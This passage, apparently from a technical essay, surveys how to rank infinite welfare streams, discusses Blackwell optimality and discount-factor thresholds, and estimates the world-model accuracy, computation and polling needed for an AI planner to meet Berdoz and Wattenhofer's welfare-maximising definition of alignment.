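The last figure shows a flaw, since doubling every outcome should double the value exactly. The result also depends on the order of addition. If we add up the possible outcomes one at a time instead of going through all the welfare levels, we get 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω instead of L. Ord tentatively suggests arranging the outcomes from worst to best and adding up over probability from 0 to 1, so that doubling every outcome should double the total.

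Another problem is that L exceeds every welfare level that the reform could produce. Someone with a guaranteed benefit worth L should be willing to exchange it for the reform, and would then regret the exchange whatever happened. Lin, in Russell and Isaacs's example, makes a similar mistake with her tickets. Ord's best guess is that the principle against such exchanges fails in infinite cases. But valuing the gamble at any finite amount would also be wrong, because cutting it off after enough tosses would still leave a higher expected value.

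A chance p of the stream (1, 1, 1, …) has value pω, which is greater than L and every finite number, even if p is one in a trillion. Hyperreal expected values are therefore fanatical. Ord doubts that a different way of valuing infinite options would solve this, since very large finite stakes raise the same difficulty. He suggests that morality may sometimes permit us to choose less than the best. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment does not permit this, because it requires every action to maximise expected value.

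Ord lists several other limitations. The choice of ω as the unit, instead of some other infinite number, is arbitrary. There is no smallest infinite hyperreal, so a sum that runs up to ω includes terms beyond ω/2 that correspond to no finite date. In continuous time, where integrals replace sums, the method uses the running total only at whole-numbered times and can miss what happens in between.

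The method adds up only finite amounts. Suppose each step contained infinitely many people with a combined welfare of ω. Multiplying by the number of steps, also ω, would give ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, …) has the same value, since the first n odd numbers add up to n². The two streams would tie even though the one with infinitely many people is better at every step.

### Why infinite reorderings matter

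All the rules discussed so far satisfy finite anonymity, but one might want a stronger kind of impartiality, in which even rearranging infinitely many steps makes no difference. Strong Pareto rules this out. Moving the 1s in the odd stream, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), from steps 1, 3, 5, … to steps 3, 5, 7, …, and the 0s from steps 2, 4, 6, 8, … to steps 1, 2, 4, 6, …, gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). This uses every step's welfare level exactly once, so the stronger impartiality would rank the two streams equally. But the odd stream is better at step 1 and equal everywhere else, so strong Pareto ranks it higher.

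Goodman and Lederman (2024) show in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that even a weaker requirement, combined with strong Pareto, prevents a complete ranking. The requirement is that reordering two streams in the same way must not change their ranking, though a reordered stream may differ in value from the original. Their proof applies to the odd and even streams.

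Suppose the odd stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) were better than the even stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4 and so on turns each stream into the other. If reordering both streams in the same way preserves their ranking, the even stream would also have to be better, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out the even stream being better, so only a tie remains. But the odd stream is better than (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), so in a tie the even stream would have to be better than it too. Swapping steps 2 and 3, steps 4 and 5 and so on exchanges the even stream with this third stream, which would reverse their ranking. The odd and even streams therefore cannot be ranked, even as equal.

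Overtaking, catching up and the limit rule all rank the odd stream higher, so they violate this requirement. Goodman and Lederman consider that a defect, particularly when infinitely many people live at the same time and have no natural order. They favour a rule that adds the differences between two streams and ranks them only if the result does not depend on the order of addition. For streams with finitely many welfare levels, they prove that no rule satisfying their axioms ranks more pairs. Losing the odd–even comparison is easier to accept for people scattered through space than for successive states of one society, where the order of events is part of what happens.

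### Why no real-valued function works

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Continuity roughly means that very small changes at every step cannot reverse a strict preference. The stream that starts at 4 and then stays slightly above 5, from the discussion of Koopmans's axioms, illustrates the conflict.

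In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function that assigns each stream a real number satisfies both conditions. As Cai and Nitta note, Koopmans had remarked in 1960 that there is "not enough room in the set of real numbers" for all the levels of satisfaction that an infinite future could offer.

The proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s. Suppose a function F gives each of them a real number and satisfies both conditions. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. For each real number x between 0 and 1, construct two streams:

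- In a(x), welfare at step n is 1 if rₙ is less than x, and 0 otherwise.
- b(x) is the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1.

By strong Pareto, F(b(x)) is greater than F(a(x)), so there is a gap between these two values on the number line.

For any larger number y, the stream a(y) has a 1 wherever a(x) does, and also at infinitely many other steps, because infinitely many fractions lie between x and y. The stream b(x) has only one more 1 than a(x). If a(y) has a 0 at that step, we can move the extra 1 in b(x) to a step where a(y) has a 1 and a(x) does not. This swaps only two steps, so by finite anonymity it does not change the value of b(x). Then a(y) is at least as good as b(x) at every step and better at some, so F(a(y)) is greater than F(b(x)). The gap for y therefore lies entirely above the gap for x.

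Every real number between 0 and 1 thus has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But we can put all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that we cannot do this with the real numbers.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

The theorem does not rule out a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions without assigning real numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that one exists. He started with the comparisons that the two conditions require, placing one stream above another if some finite reordering of the first is at least as good at every step and better at some. This leaves many pairs unranked. A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn shows that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one, but its proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for ranking the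 remaining pairs.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that this gap cannot be filled, because no complete ranking with both properties is measurable. So if we draw two streams at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second is not well defined.

Suppose the ranking were measurable for streams of 0s and 1s, and that each step of two streams were set by a separate fair coin toss. Finite reorderings don't affect whether the first stream is better, and a theorem about random sequences implies that the probability of such an event must be 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream has the same probability of being better. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0 and almost all pairs tie.

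Some stream z must then tie with almost every other stream. Reversing the first coin toss in each stream that ties with z makes that stream strictly better or worse by strong Pareto, so it no longer ties with z. But the reversed streams are just as likely to come up as the originals, so they also make up almost all streams, which contradicts the claim that almost every stream ties with z.

Sets that are not measurable in this sense exist only if we assume a strong form of the axiom of choice. Zame concludes that the weaker axioms that suffice for most of economics are not enough to prove or disprove that a complete ranking with both properties exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific complete ranking and prove that it has both properties. Luc Lauwers (2010) and Ram Sewak Dubey (2011) reached similar conclusions by deriving a different kind of set whose existence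 also depends on the axiom of choice. Any explicit ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity therefore leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

Zame also claimed that any ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs without a strict ranking, in a technical sense of "almost all". Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) refute this claim in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, although Zame's other theorems stand. The error was to assume that two sets must have a negligible union if neither contains a measurable set of positive size. This can be false when the sets are not measurable.

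Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modify Svensson's construction so that two streams tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other. If we draw two streams at random, with each welfare level chosen independently between 0 and 1, they tie with probability zero. A complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity can therefore strictly rank almost all pairs.

This result does not help an AI choose between two futures, because it depends on the same extension theorem. The theorem yields some rankings in which the odd stream is better than the even stream, and others in which it is worse. These rankings can also place a stream with a smaller finite total higher. For example, (0.9, 0, 0, …) may rank above (0.6, 0.6, 0, …), since no reordering makes either stream at least as good as the other at every step.

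### What the discounted sum gives up

The discounted sum is explicit and assigns a real number to every bounded stream, so it ranks every pair of such streams. It satisfies strong Pareto if γ is above 0, because every step then has some weight. By Basu and Mitra's theorem, it must violate finite anonymity. For example, swapping the first two entries of (1, 0, 0, …) gives (0, 1, 0, …) and changes the score from 1 to γ.

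| Rule for bounded streams | Explicit | Ranks every pair | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, 0 < γ < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overtaking, catching up, limit of discounted differences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest level that the average keeps approaching | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hyperreal sum with one fixed ultrafilter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Svensson's and Greinecker and Nielsen's rankings | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

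Any explicit rule that ranks every pair of bounded welfare streams and satisfies strong Pareto must sometimes treat a welfare level differently because of when it occurs. Choosing different weights would therefore not avoid this problem.

This does not justify any particular amount of discounting. Raising γ makes the violation small for neighbouring steps, but not for distant ones. At γ = 0.999, delaying one point of welfare by a single step lowers the discounted total by 0.001 points, while delaying it by 5,000 steps lowers the total by 0.993.

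The theorems also concern the set of all bounded streams, but a planner may need to compare far fewer. If every stream that an AI considers eventually repeats, the difference between any two of them also eventually repeats. Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit rule then ranks every pair explicitly and satisfies both conditions.

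## Policies that stay best as the discount factor approaches one

An AI that chooses among the policies in a given model doesn't have to rank every possible welfare stream. With finitely many states and actions, it needs to compare only finitely many policies, for example 59,049 if there are ten states and three actions in each. (These are the policies that fix one action for each state. Whatever γ is, one of them is best.)

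A policy is average optimal if, from every starting state, no other policy has a higher long-run average of expected welfare,

$$g^{\pi}(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right].$$

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises expected discounted welfare for every γ above some threshold below 1. The idea is named after David Blackwell, the mathematician who introduced it in 1962.

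In the choice between futures A and B, the policy that leads to B is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every discount factor γ above about 0.871. People therefore agree on B even if they use different values of γ, as long as all their values are above this threshold. If each step is a year, Stern and Nordhaus both use values above it.

### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

Blackwell proved that every model with finitely many states and actions has a policy that stays optimal as the discount factor γ approaches one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) presents his proof. Under a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations, one per state, whose coefficients depend on γ. Each state's value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. For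 policies A and B, the difference is (4 − 8γ⁵)/(1 − γ).

The values of two policies can cross only finitely many times as γ rises, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. There are also finitely many pairs of policies and starting states, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1. For γ between that crossing and 1, the order of the policies never changes, so a policy that is best for one such γ is best for all of them.

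Grand-Clément and Petrik show that two policies can swap rank any number of times before the last crossing, at any chosen values of γ, if the model has enough states. So a designer who finds the same best policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can't conclude that it will stay best at higher values of γ.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which ties cause a further complication. The first action yields 1 at once and nothing afterwards; the second yields 0, then 6, then −8; and the third yields 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second from there to 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 onwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so a planner that used this value might choose it, although it is worse at every other γ above 1/2. They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor, here 3/4, as the point above which every policy that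 is best for some γ is Blackwell optimal.

### What the average leaves out

Since the long-run average ignores any finite stretch of time, an average-optimal policy may include a temporary sacrifice that achieves nothing. Blackwell optimality removes this defect. The table compares three futures with a steady welfare of 6:

| Future | Average | Lead over the steady future in discounted welfare | Compared with the steady future |
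|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for 1,000 steps, then 6 | 6 | −6(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) | Worse for every γ |
| 5, then 7, then 6 forever | 6 | −(1 − γ) | Worse for every γ |
| 0 for 1,000 steps, then 6.01 | 6.01 | (6.01γ¹⁰⁰⁰ − 6)/(1 − γ) | Better for γ above 0.999998 |

In the first row, the averages are equal, but the loss approaches 6,000 points as γ approaches 1. A policy that leads to this future therefore cannot be Blackwell optimal if the steady future is available.

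For γ close to 1, we can write the value of any policy as

$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+h+c\,(1-\gamma)+\dots,$$

where g is the long-run average and h measures the gains and losses on the way to it. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest g, then the highest h among policies that tie on g, then the highest c, and so on. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, describe the notions of optimality that result from stopping this comparison early. Stopping after g gives average optimality, and stopping after h gives what the field calls bias optimality. In a model with n states, n terms are always enough for Blackwell optimality.

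The future in the second row of the table has the same average and the same total as the steady one over the first two steps, and loses only because the extra point comes second. Blackwell optimality therefore favours earlier welfare when all else is equal, which violates finite anonymity. A designer who wants to treat all times alike should stop the comparison after h, where the two futures tie.

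Like the undiscounted rules for streams, Blackwell optimality sets no limit on sacrifices for a permanent gain, such as the thousand steps at 0 in the third row. If each step is a year, Stern and Nordhaus would both reject this future, because their discount factors are far below the threshold. People who use different values of γ will all favor a Blackwell-optimal policy only if all their values exceed the threshold for that decision.

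The strict priority of g over h is more attractive in narrower tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to train language models to answer correctly first and briefly second. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 90% of the time after 200 steps and another is right 80% of the time after 50. If the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by γ at each step, the more accurate method has the higher expected reward only when γ is above about 0.9992.

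### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

If designers knew the threshold, they could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a larger γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik give the first general bound for this purpose. They assume that all probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m. Two policies have equal values only where a certain polynomial is zero, and this polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. Multiplying it by a power of m turns its coefficients into whole numbers. By a 1979 theorem of Siegfried Rump, two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing must keep some distance from 1. For S states and rewards of at most R/m in size, the distance is more than

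$$\eta=\frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N},\qquad N=2S-1,\quad L=2\,S\,R\,m^{2S}\,4^{S}.$$

This distance η is tiny even for small models. Modelling the choice between A and B takes eight states, and the formula gives an η of about 10⁻¹¹⁷, although the true threshold is 0.871. Applying the planning equation repeatedly at γ = 1 − η would take about 10¹¹⁷ rounds to shrink the largest error to a hundredth of its initial size, compared with 44 rounds at γ = 0.9. Linear programming is faster because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ, not on 1/(1−γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in time polynomial in the size of the model.

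Gaubert and colleagues improve the bound greatly. They only need to separate a root from 1, not from every other root, and they estimate the coefficients more tightly. For a model without chance, with n states and whole-number rewards of at most R, the threshold is at most

$$1-\frac{1}{24\,R\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

For A and B, this is about 0.9999997, which would take 14 million rounds. The bounds are much closer to one when outcomes depend on chance. In a model with 100 states, welfare levels up to 10 and probabilities in whole per cent, Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound has about 93,000 nines after the decimal point before any other digit, and Gaubert and colleagues' bound has about 500.

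*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) obtains the strongest bounds so far by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. But better proofs cannot remove the problem altogether. The paper cites models with chance in which the effective horizon at the true threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states. With 300 states, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

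The number of states alone does not bound the threshold discount factor away from 1. Suppose an AI can keep welfare at 6 or accept one step at 0 in return for 6 + ε forever. Accepting the loss is better only when the discount factor exceeds 6/(6 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. If the AI has to estimate ε from data, it may not know whether ε is positive. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, construct learning methods whose probability of choosing a wrong policy shrinks to zero as data accumulate. However, they prove that a learner can stop with confidence after a finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the model's optimality equations.

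Systems that learn with neural networks face practical limits well before such extremes. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a γ close to 1 makes training less stable and slower. They also give an example in which the policy with the highest discounted total has the lowest undiscounted total, however close γ is to 1. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the theorem assumes a fixed model, while one of the rewards in the example is γ itself, so the model changes with the discount factor.

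### Uncertain probabilities and aversion to risk

A cautious designer may not trust a single estimate of the transition probabilities. In a robust decision process, the probabilities can lie anywhere in a given set, and the designer judges each policy by its worst case. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) finds that the results depend on the shape of that set.

If the uncertainty about each action in each state is separate from the rest, an average-optimal policy always exists, but a Blackwell-optimal one may not, because the worst-case values of two policies can cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1. This cannot happen when the probabilities are known. However, there is always a policy that comes within any given margin ε of the best achievable welfare per step once γ is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the policies with this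 property are exactly the average-optimal ones. This criterion therefore has the same weakness as the average, since a loss of 6,000 points spread over an ever longer horizon eventually falls below any ε.

Blackwell-optimal policies exist if the set of possible transition probabilities is "definable", meaning roughly that sufficiently simple functions describe it. Nearly all the sets people use in practice are definable, such as the set of all probabilities within a certain distance of an estimate. If the uncertainties about different actions in the same state are linked, even an average-optimal policy may not exist, or it may have to depend on past states and actions.

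Aversion to risk causes a different difficulty. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, replace the expected total with

$$\frac1b\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,bX}\right],$$

where X is the discounted total and a negative b expresses aversion to risk. With b = −0.1, a fair coin toss between totals of 0 and 10 counts as 3.8 instead of 5. Discounting shrinks later stakes, and the planner cares less about risk when stakes are small, so after t steps it behaves as if b were bγᵗ. The best action in a given state can then change over time. The planner has to consider infinitely many time-dependent policies, and the argument from a last crossing fails.

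A weaker result still holds for the policy that applies, at every step, the rule the best discounted plan uses at step n. For each n, this policy has the best risk-sensitive long-run average once γ is close enough to 1. Pitera and Stettner state this for models in which every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. That condition excludes irreversible events such as extinction, which are the risks a government would most want to avoid. Pitera and Stettner also warn against holding γ fixed and looking at what the plan eventually does. By then the discounted stakes are so small that the planner is almost indifferent to risk, and its actions may differ from those that are best for a planner that stays risk-averse.

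### Waiting forever

Blackwell's theorem can also fail when the number of states is infinite. Suppose a society has welfare 1 while it prepares a reform. If it stops preparing at step k, its welfare is 2 − 1/k from then on. The state must record how long the society has prepared, so there are infinitely many states even though welfare stays between 1 and 2.

If the society stops at step k, the long-run average is 2 − 1/k, so stopping later is always better. If it never stops, the average is 1, the same as stopping at the first step and worse than stopping at any later step. No policy reaches an average of 2, so there is no best policy, as in the earlier example of the growing fund. An AI that postponed the reform whenever postponing raised the average would never carry it out. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) notes that, with infinitely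 many states, even policies that use the whole past may fail to reach the best value.

A discount factor below 1 restores a best policy. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the discounted welfare sum for stopping at step k is

$$1+\gamma^{k-1}\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

The term after the 1 is zero at k = 1, positive for larger k, and shrinks towards zero as k grows, so it has a maximum. Waiting one more step is worthwhile as long as k² is less than the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the society should stop when k reaches the square root of that horizon.

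| γ | Effective horizon | Best step to stop | Welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 1.90 or 1.91 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 32 | 1.97 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 1.999 |

The best step at which to stop keeps getting later as γ rises, so no policy is Blackwell optimal, and there is no threshold above which people with different discount factors all agree on when to stop. If the society had to stop by step 1,000, the model would be finite again, and stopping at step 1,000 would be Blackwell optimal, with a threshold of about 0.999999.

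Another remedy is to accept slightly less than the best, although Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment rules this out. An AI that required only an average within 0.001 of 2 could stop at step 1,000 without discounting.

### Choosing a horizon for a general agent

An agent that has to act in environments nobody has specified in advance cannot easily avoid this problem. Hutter studies an idealised agent of this kind, whose state is its entire history, and calls its horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. People can use the agent's lifetime as the horizon if they know it, but how long they run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Using a constant discount factor γ instead still leaves the effective horizon an arbitrary choice.

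Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age. If the welfare of step k has weight k^(−α), the weight halves between step k and step 2^(1/α) × k, so an older agent looks further ahead. He compares this to people, who at age k rarely plan much more than k years ahead. The weights depend on the date, not on the delay, so they don't cause the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounting. But they make a young agent very short-sighted. With α = 2, the agent in the waiting example would stop preparing at step 2.

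One could instead find the best action for each finite lifetime and let the lifetime grow without limit. Hutter shows that this can fail, using an agent that can earn l days of holiday, each with reward 1, by working for √l days without reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. On any given day, working is the best choice if the lifetime is long enough, so an agent with an unlimited lifetime always works and never receives any reward. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give it a reward on two thirds of all days.

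Hutter suspects that an unlimited horizon is harmless when effects don't reach too far across time, but he has no proof. He leaves open whether the choice of horizon matters little as long as the horizon is very large, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶ steps. It would matter a great deal in the waiting example, because an AI with that lifetime would stop preparing at about the square root of it, after roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ steps, and nobody now alive would see the reform.

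## What an AI must know and compute to meet the criterion

Under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, an agent is aligned only if it always takes the best action. No agent that plans with an imperfect model and a sample of opinions can promise this, so they also define a weaker standard. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

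$$\mathcal W^{\pi}(s)\ge\max_{\pi'}\mathcal W^{\pi'}(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The tolerance ε is the amount of expected discounted welfare that the agent may lose compared with the best policy. δ is the allowed probability that the loss exceeds ε because of unlucky random sampling by the planner. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, discounted totals lie between 0 and 10, so ε = 1 allows a loss of 10% of the possible range.

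### How accurate the world model must be

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem gives a sufficient condition for such a policy to exist. If the world model is accurate enough, a planner can compute the policy with an amount of computation that does not depend on the number of possible states. The theorem covers every power mean with a finite exponent.

It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities p of the next state and the model's probabilities p̂:

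$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two agree and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. If an event has a true probability of 1/2 and the model puts it at 1/2 + x, the divergence is about 2x². The theorem requires that, for every state and action,

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)<\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}{8\,\Delta U^2},$$

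where ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility.

The sixth power arises because the horizon, 1/(1−γ), enters the proof three times and the result is then squared. A divergence of d misplaces at most √(d/2) of the probability. The planner may misjudge the value of a misplaced future by up to ΔU/(1−γ), the whole range of discounted totals, which gives the first factor. The second comes from these errors adding up over the simulated steps, and the third from the agent acting on faulty estimates at every real step. The total loss is therefore at most √(8d)·ΔU/(1−γ)³. Requiring this to stay below ε and squaring both sides gives the limit on d.

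For a tolerance of 10% of the possible range, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.9 and 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the model may misjudge a 50% chance by at most 0.025 percentage points. Estimating a probability with a standard error that small takes 4 million observations of the same action in the same state. Rare events are also a problem, because a model that estimates a one-in-a-million risk at half its true size exceeds the limit.

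The condition applies to every state, including those no society has ever been in. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call building a reliable world model the main practical challenge. They add that measuring a model's accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, and suggest using a conservative estimate instead.

The theorem's limit is stricter than necessary. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual proofs about model error overcount, because they add the same share of misplaced probability at each step until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the real one, and obtain the smallest possible bound on the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value. An agent that follows the best policy according to its model loses at most twice this amount of value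 compared with the policy that is actually best.

We can apply this result to the social process, where a modelling error affects both the next state and the welfare expected from it. If the model assigns a share τ of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step, the loss is at most 2τ/(1 − γ + γτ) of the possible range of cumulative discounted welfare. The table shows how much modelling error a 10% tolerance allows.

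| γ | Theorem's limit on the divergence | Allowed error in a 50% chance, by the theorem | Allowed error, from Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 points | 0.52 points |
| 0.95 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.006 points | 0.26 points |
| 0.99 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00025 points | 0.053 points |

This is a large improvement, but a better proof cannot remove the difficulty entirely, because some small errors do have large effects. Lobel and Parr show this with a state that yields a reward of 1 at every step forever. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step that the reward drops to 0 permanently. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 100, but the model's estimate is about 50. The error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98.

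### How the planner works

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove their theorem by describing a planner that meets the standard. They adapt it from Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, who assumed a perfect simulator and known rewards. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. It simulates each available action K times with the world model, which gives K possible next states per action.
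2. It asks a random sample of n citizens to rate these states, combines their ratings of each state with the power mean, and averages over the K states. The result estimates the action's immediate welfare.
3. It simulates each action another C times and repeats the whole procedure from each resulting state, until it has looked H steps ahead. It counts everything after that as 0.
4. It works backwards from the last step. The estimate for an action is its immediate welfare plus γ times the average value of its C next states, and the value of a state is the highest estimate among its actions.
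5. It takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state, and starts again once society has reached the next state.

If the citizens' ratings for an action average 6 and its sampled next states have values of 20, 23 and 26, the action's estimated value at γ = 0.9 is 6 + 0.9 × 23 = 26.7.

The number of samples the planner needs does not depend on the number of possible states, because the planner only needs averages. A country has far more possible next states than any sample could cover, so a sample describes their distribution poorly. But if the values of the states are bounded, the average over C sampled states is close to the true average once C is large enough.

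### What one decision costs

Suppose γ is 0.9, utilities lie between 0 and 1, ε is 1 and the world model is perfect. If the planner's estimates are off by up to e, the chosen action can be worse than the best one by 2e. Over all discounted steps this adds up to 20e, which must not exceed ε, so each estimate must be within 0.05 of the truth. Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide this allowance equally among four sources of error, allowing 0.0125 for each: the poll, the K simulations, the C simulations and the neglected welfare after step H. The neglected welfare is worth at most 10 × 0.9ᴴ, which first falls below 0.0125 at H = 64, so the planner must look at least 64 steps ahead.

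With two actions and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formulas require K to be about 740 million and C about 60 billion. Since each simulated state branches again, the planner must simulate about 10⁷⁰⁷ states for a single decision. For the same relative tolerance, the planner needs 27 steps at γ = 0.8, 144 at γ = 0.95 and 895 at γ = 0.99.

The theorem shows only that this much computation is sufficient. Kearns and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any planner that knows the world only through a simulator needs a number of simulations that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their proof uses a tree of choices with a single reward hidden at the end of one path.

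In the case above, suppose welfare is 0 unless the agent chooses correctly between two options 22 times in a row, after which it is 1 forever. This path is worth 0.9²¹ × 10 = 1.09, more than the tolerance, so the planner has to find it among about 4 million paths with no earlier change in welfare to guide it. At γ = 0.99 and the same relative tolerance, the path can be 230 choices long, and there are more than 10⁶⁹ paths. Few real policies resemble this puzzle, because good and bad decisions usually have some early effects, and faster planners have to rely on this kind of structure.

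### Cheaper ways to plan

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. The planner can take fewer samples at later steps, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, but that still leaves about 10³⁵⁰ simulated states here. The planner can also merge identical states reached at the same step, or replace the zeros at step H with a rough estimate of later welfare.

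If the number of states is manageable, sampling the effects of every action in every state is much cheaper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the number of samples as roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{states}\times\text{actions}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

which grows only polynomially with the horizon. A society described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so the case above would take on the order of 10¹² samples. With 300 features, there are 10⁹⁰ states, and this method is impossible too.

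Other planners search selectively. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2026) describes TrailBlazer, a planner first published in 2016 that explores only states that near-optimal policies can reach. The number of samples it needs depends on how many such states there are. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) reports that TrailBlazer and two similar planners need a number of samples that grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks, but that all three are numerically inefficient.

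The existence theorem seems to have no published replies, but research on reducing the computation needed for planning has continued. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) reuses the same simulated futures to evaluate many different actions, so the number of futures does not multiply at every step. The computation it needs grows polynomially with the horizon if, roughly speaking, different actions can lead to overlapping sets of next states. In simulated control tasks with long horizons, it clearly outperformed planners that build trees. The hidden-path example has no overlap, because different choices never lead to the same state. Societies probably have more overlap, since two slightly different tax rates can lead to nearly the same economy.

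*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers avoiding step-by-step simulation. If a model misplaces a share of the probability at each step, the total misplaced share can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so an error of 0.5% per step could become 32% after 64 steps. A model that directly predicts the final value of each option has only its own prediction error, and the option it ranks highest falls short of the best one by at most twice that error. But training such a model for a government would require records of how comparable decisions turned out decades later, while a world model can be trained on what happens one step at a time.

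### Polling citizens

The theorem also determines how many people the planner must ask. If W is average utility, a sample of

$$n=\frac{N}{1+N/(2K)}$$

out of N people is enough. With K at 740 million, a country of 10 million would have to poll 9.93 million of them, which is practically a census. The sample is so large because the guarantee has to cover all the planner's estimates at once. Estimating the welfare of a single state takes far fewer people.

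The number also depends on the exponent q of the power mean. Suppose utilities lie between 1 and 10, and we want the sample's result to be within 0.1 of the truth with probability 95%. In a very large population, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's bounds give the following sample sizes for one state:

| Welfare rule | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 15,000 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 100,000 |
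| Power mean with q = −1 | 6 million |
| Worst-off person (q = −∞) | 95% of the population |

The lower q is, the more W depends on people near the bottom of the scale, whom a sample may miss. Under the worst-off rule, W can depend on just one person. If that person has a utility of 1 and everyone else has at least 5, any sample without them overestimates welfare by at least 4. A random sample of n people from a population of N misses them with probability 1 − n/N, so a sample of one million people in a country of 10 million misses them 90% of the time. The worst-off person may also differ between simulated states, so the planner cannot find them once and keep asking them. This is why the existence theorem excludes the worst-off rule.

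Knowing how utilities are distributed would help an AI estimate the worst-off person's utility from a sample. If at least 1% of people in every state were almost as badly off as the worst-off person, a random sample of 300 people would have at least a 95% chance of including one of them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave assumptions of this kind to future work.

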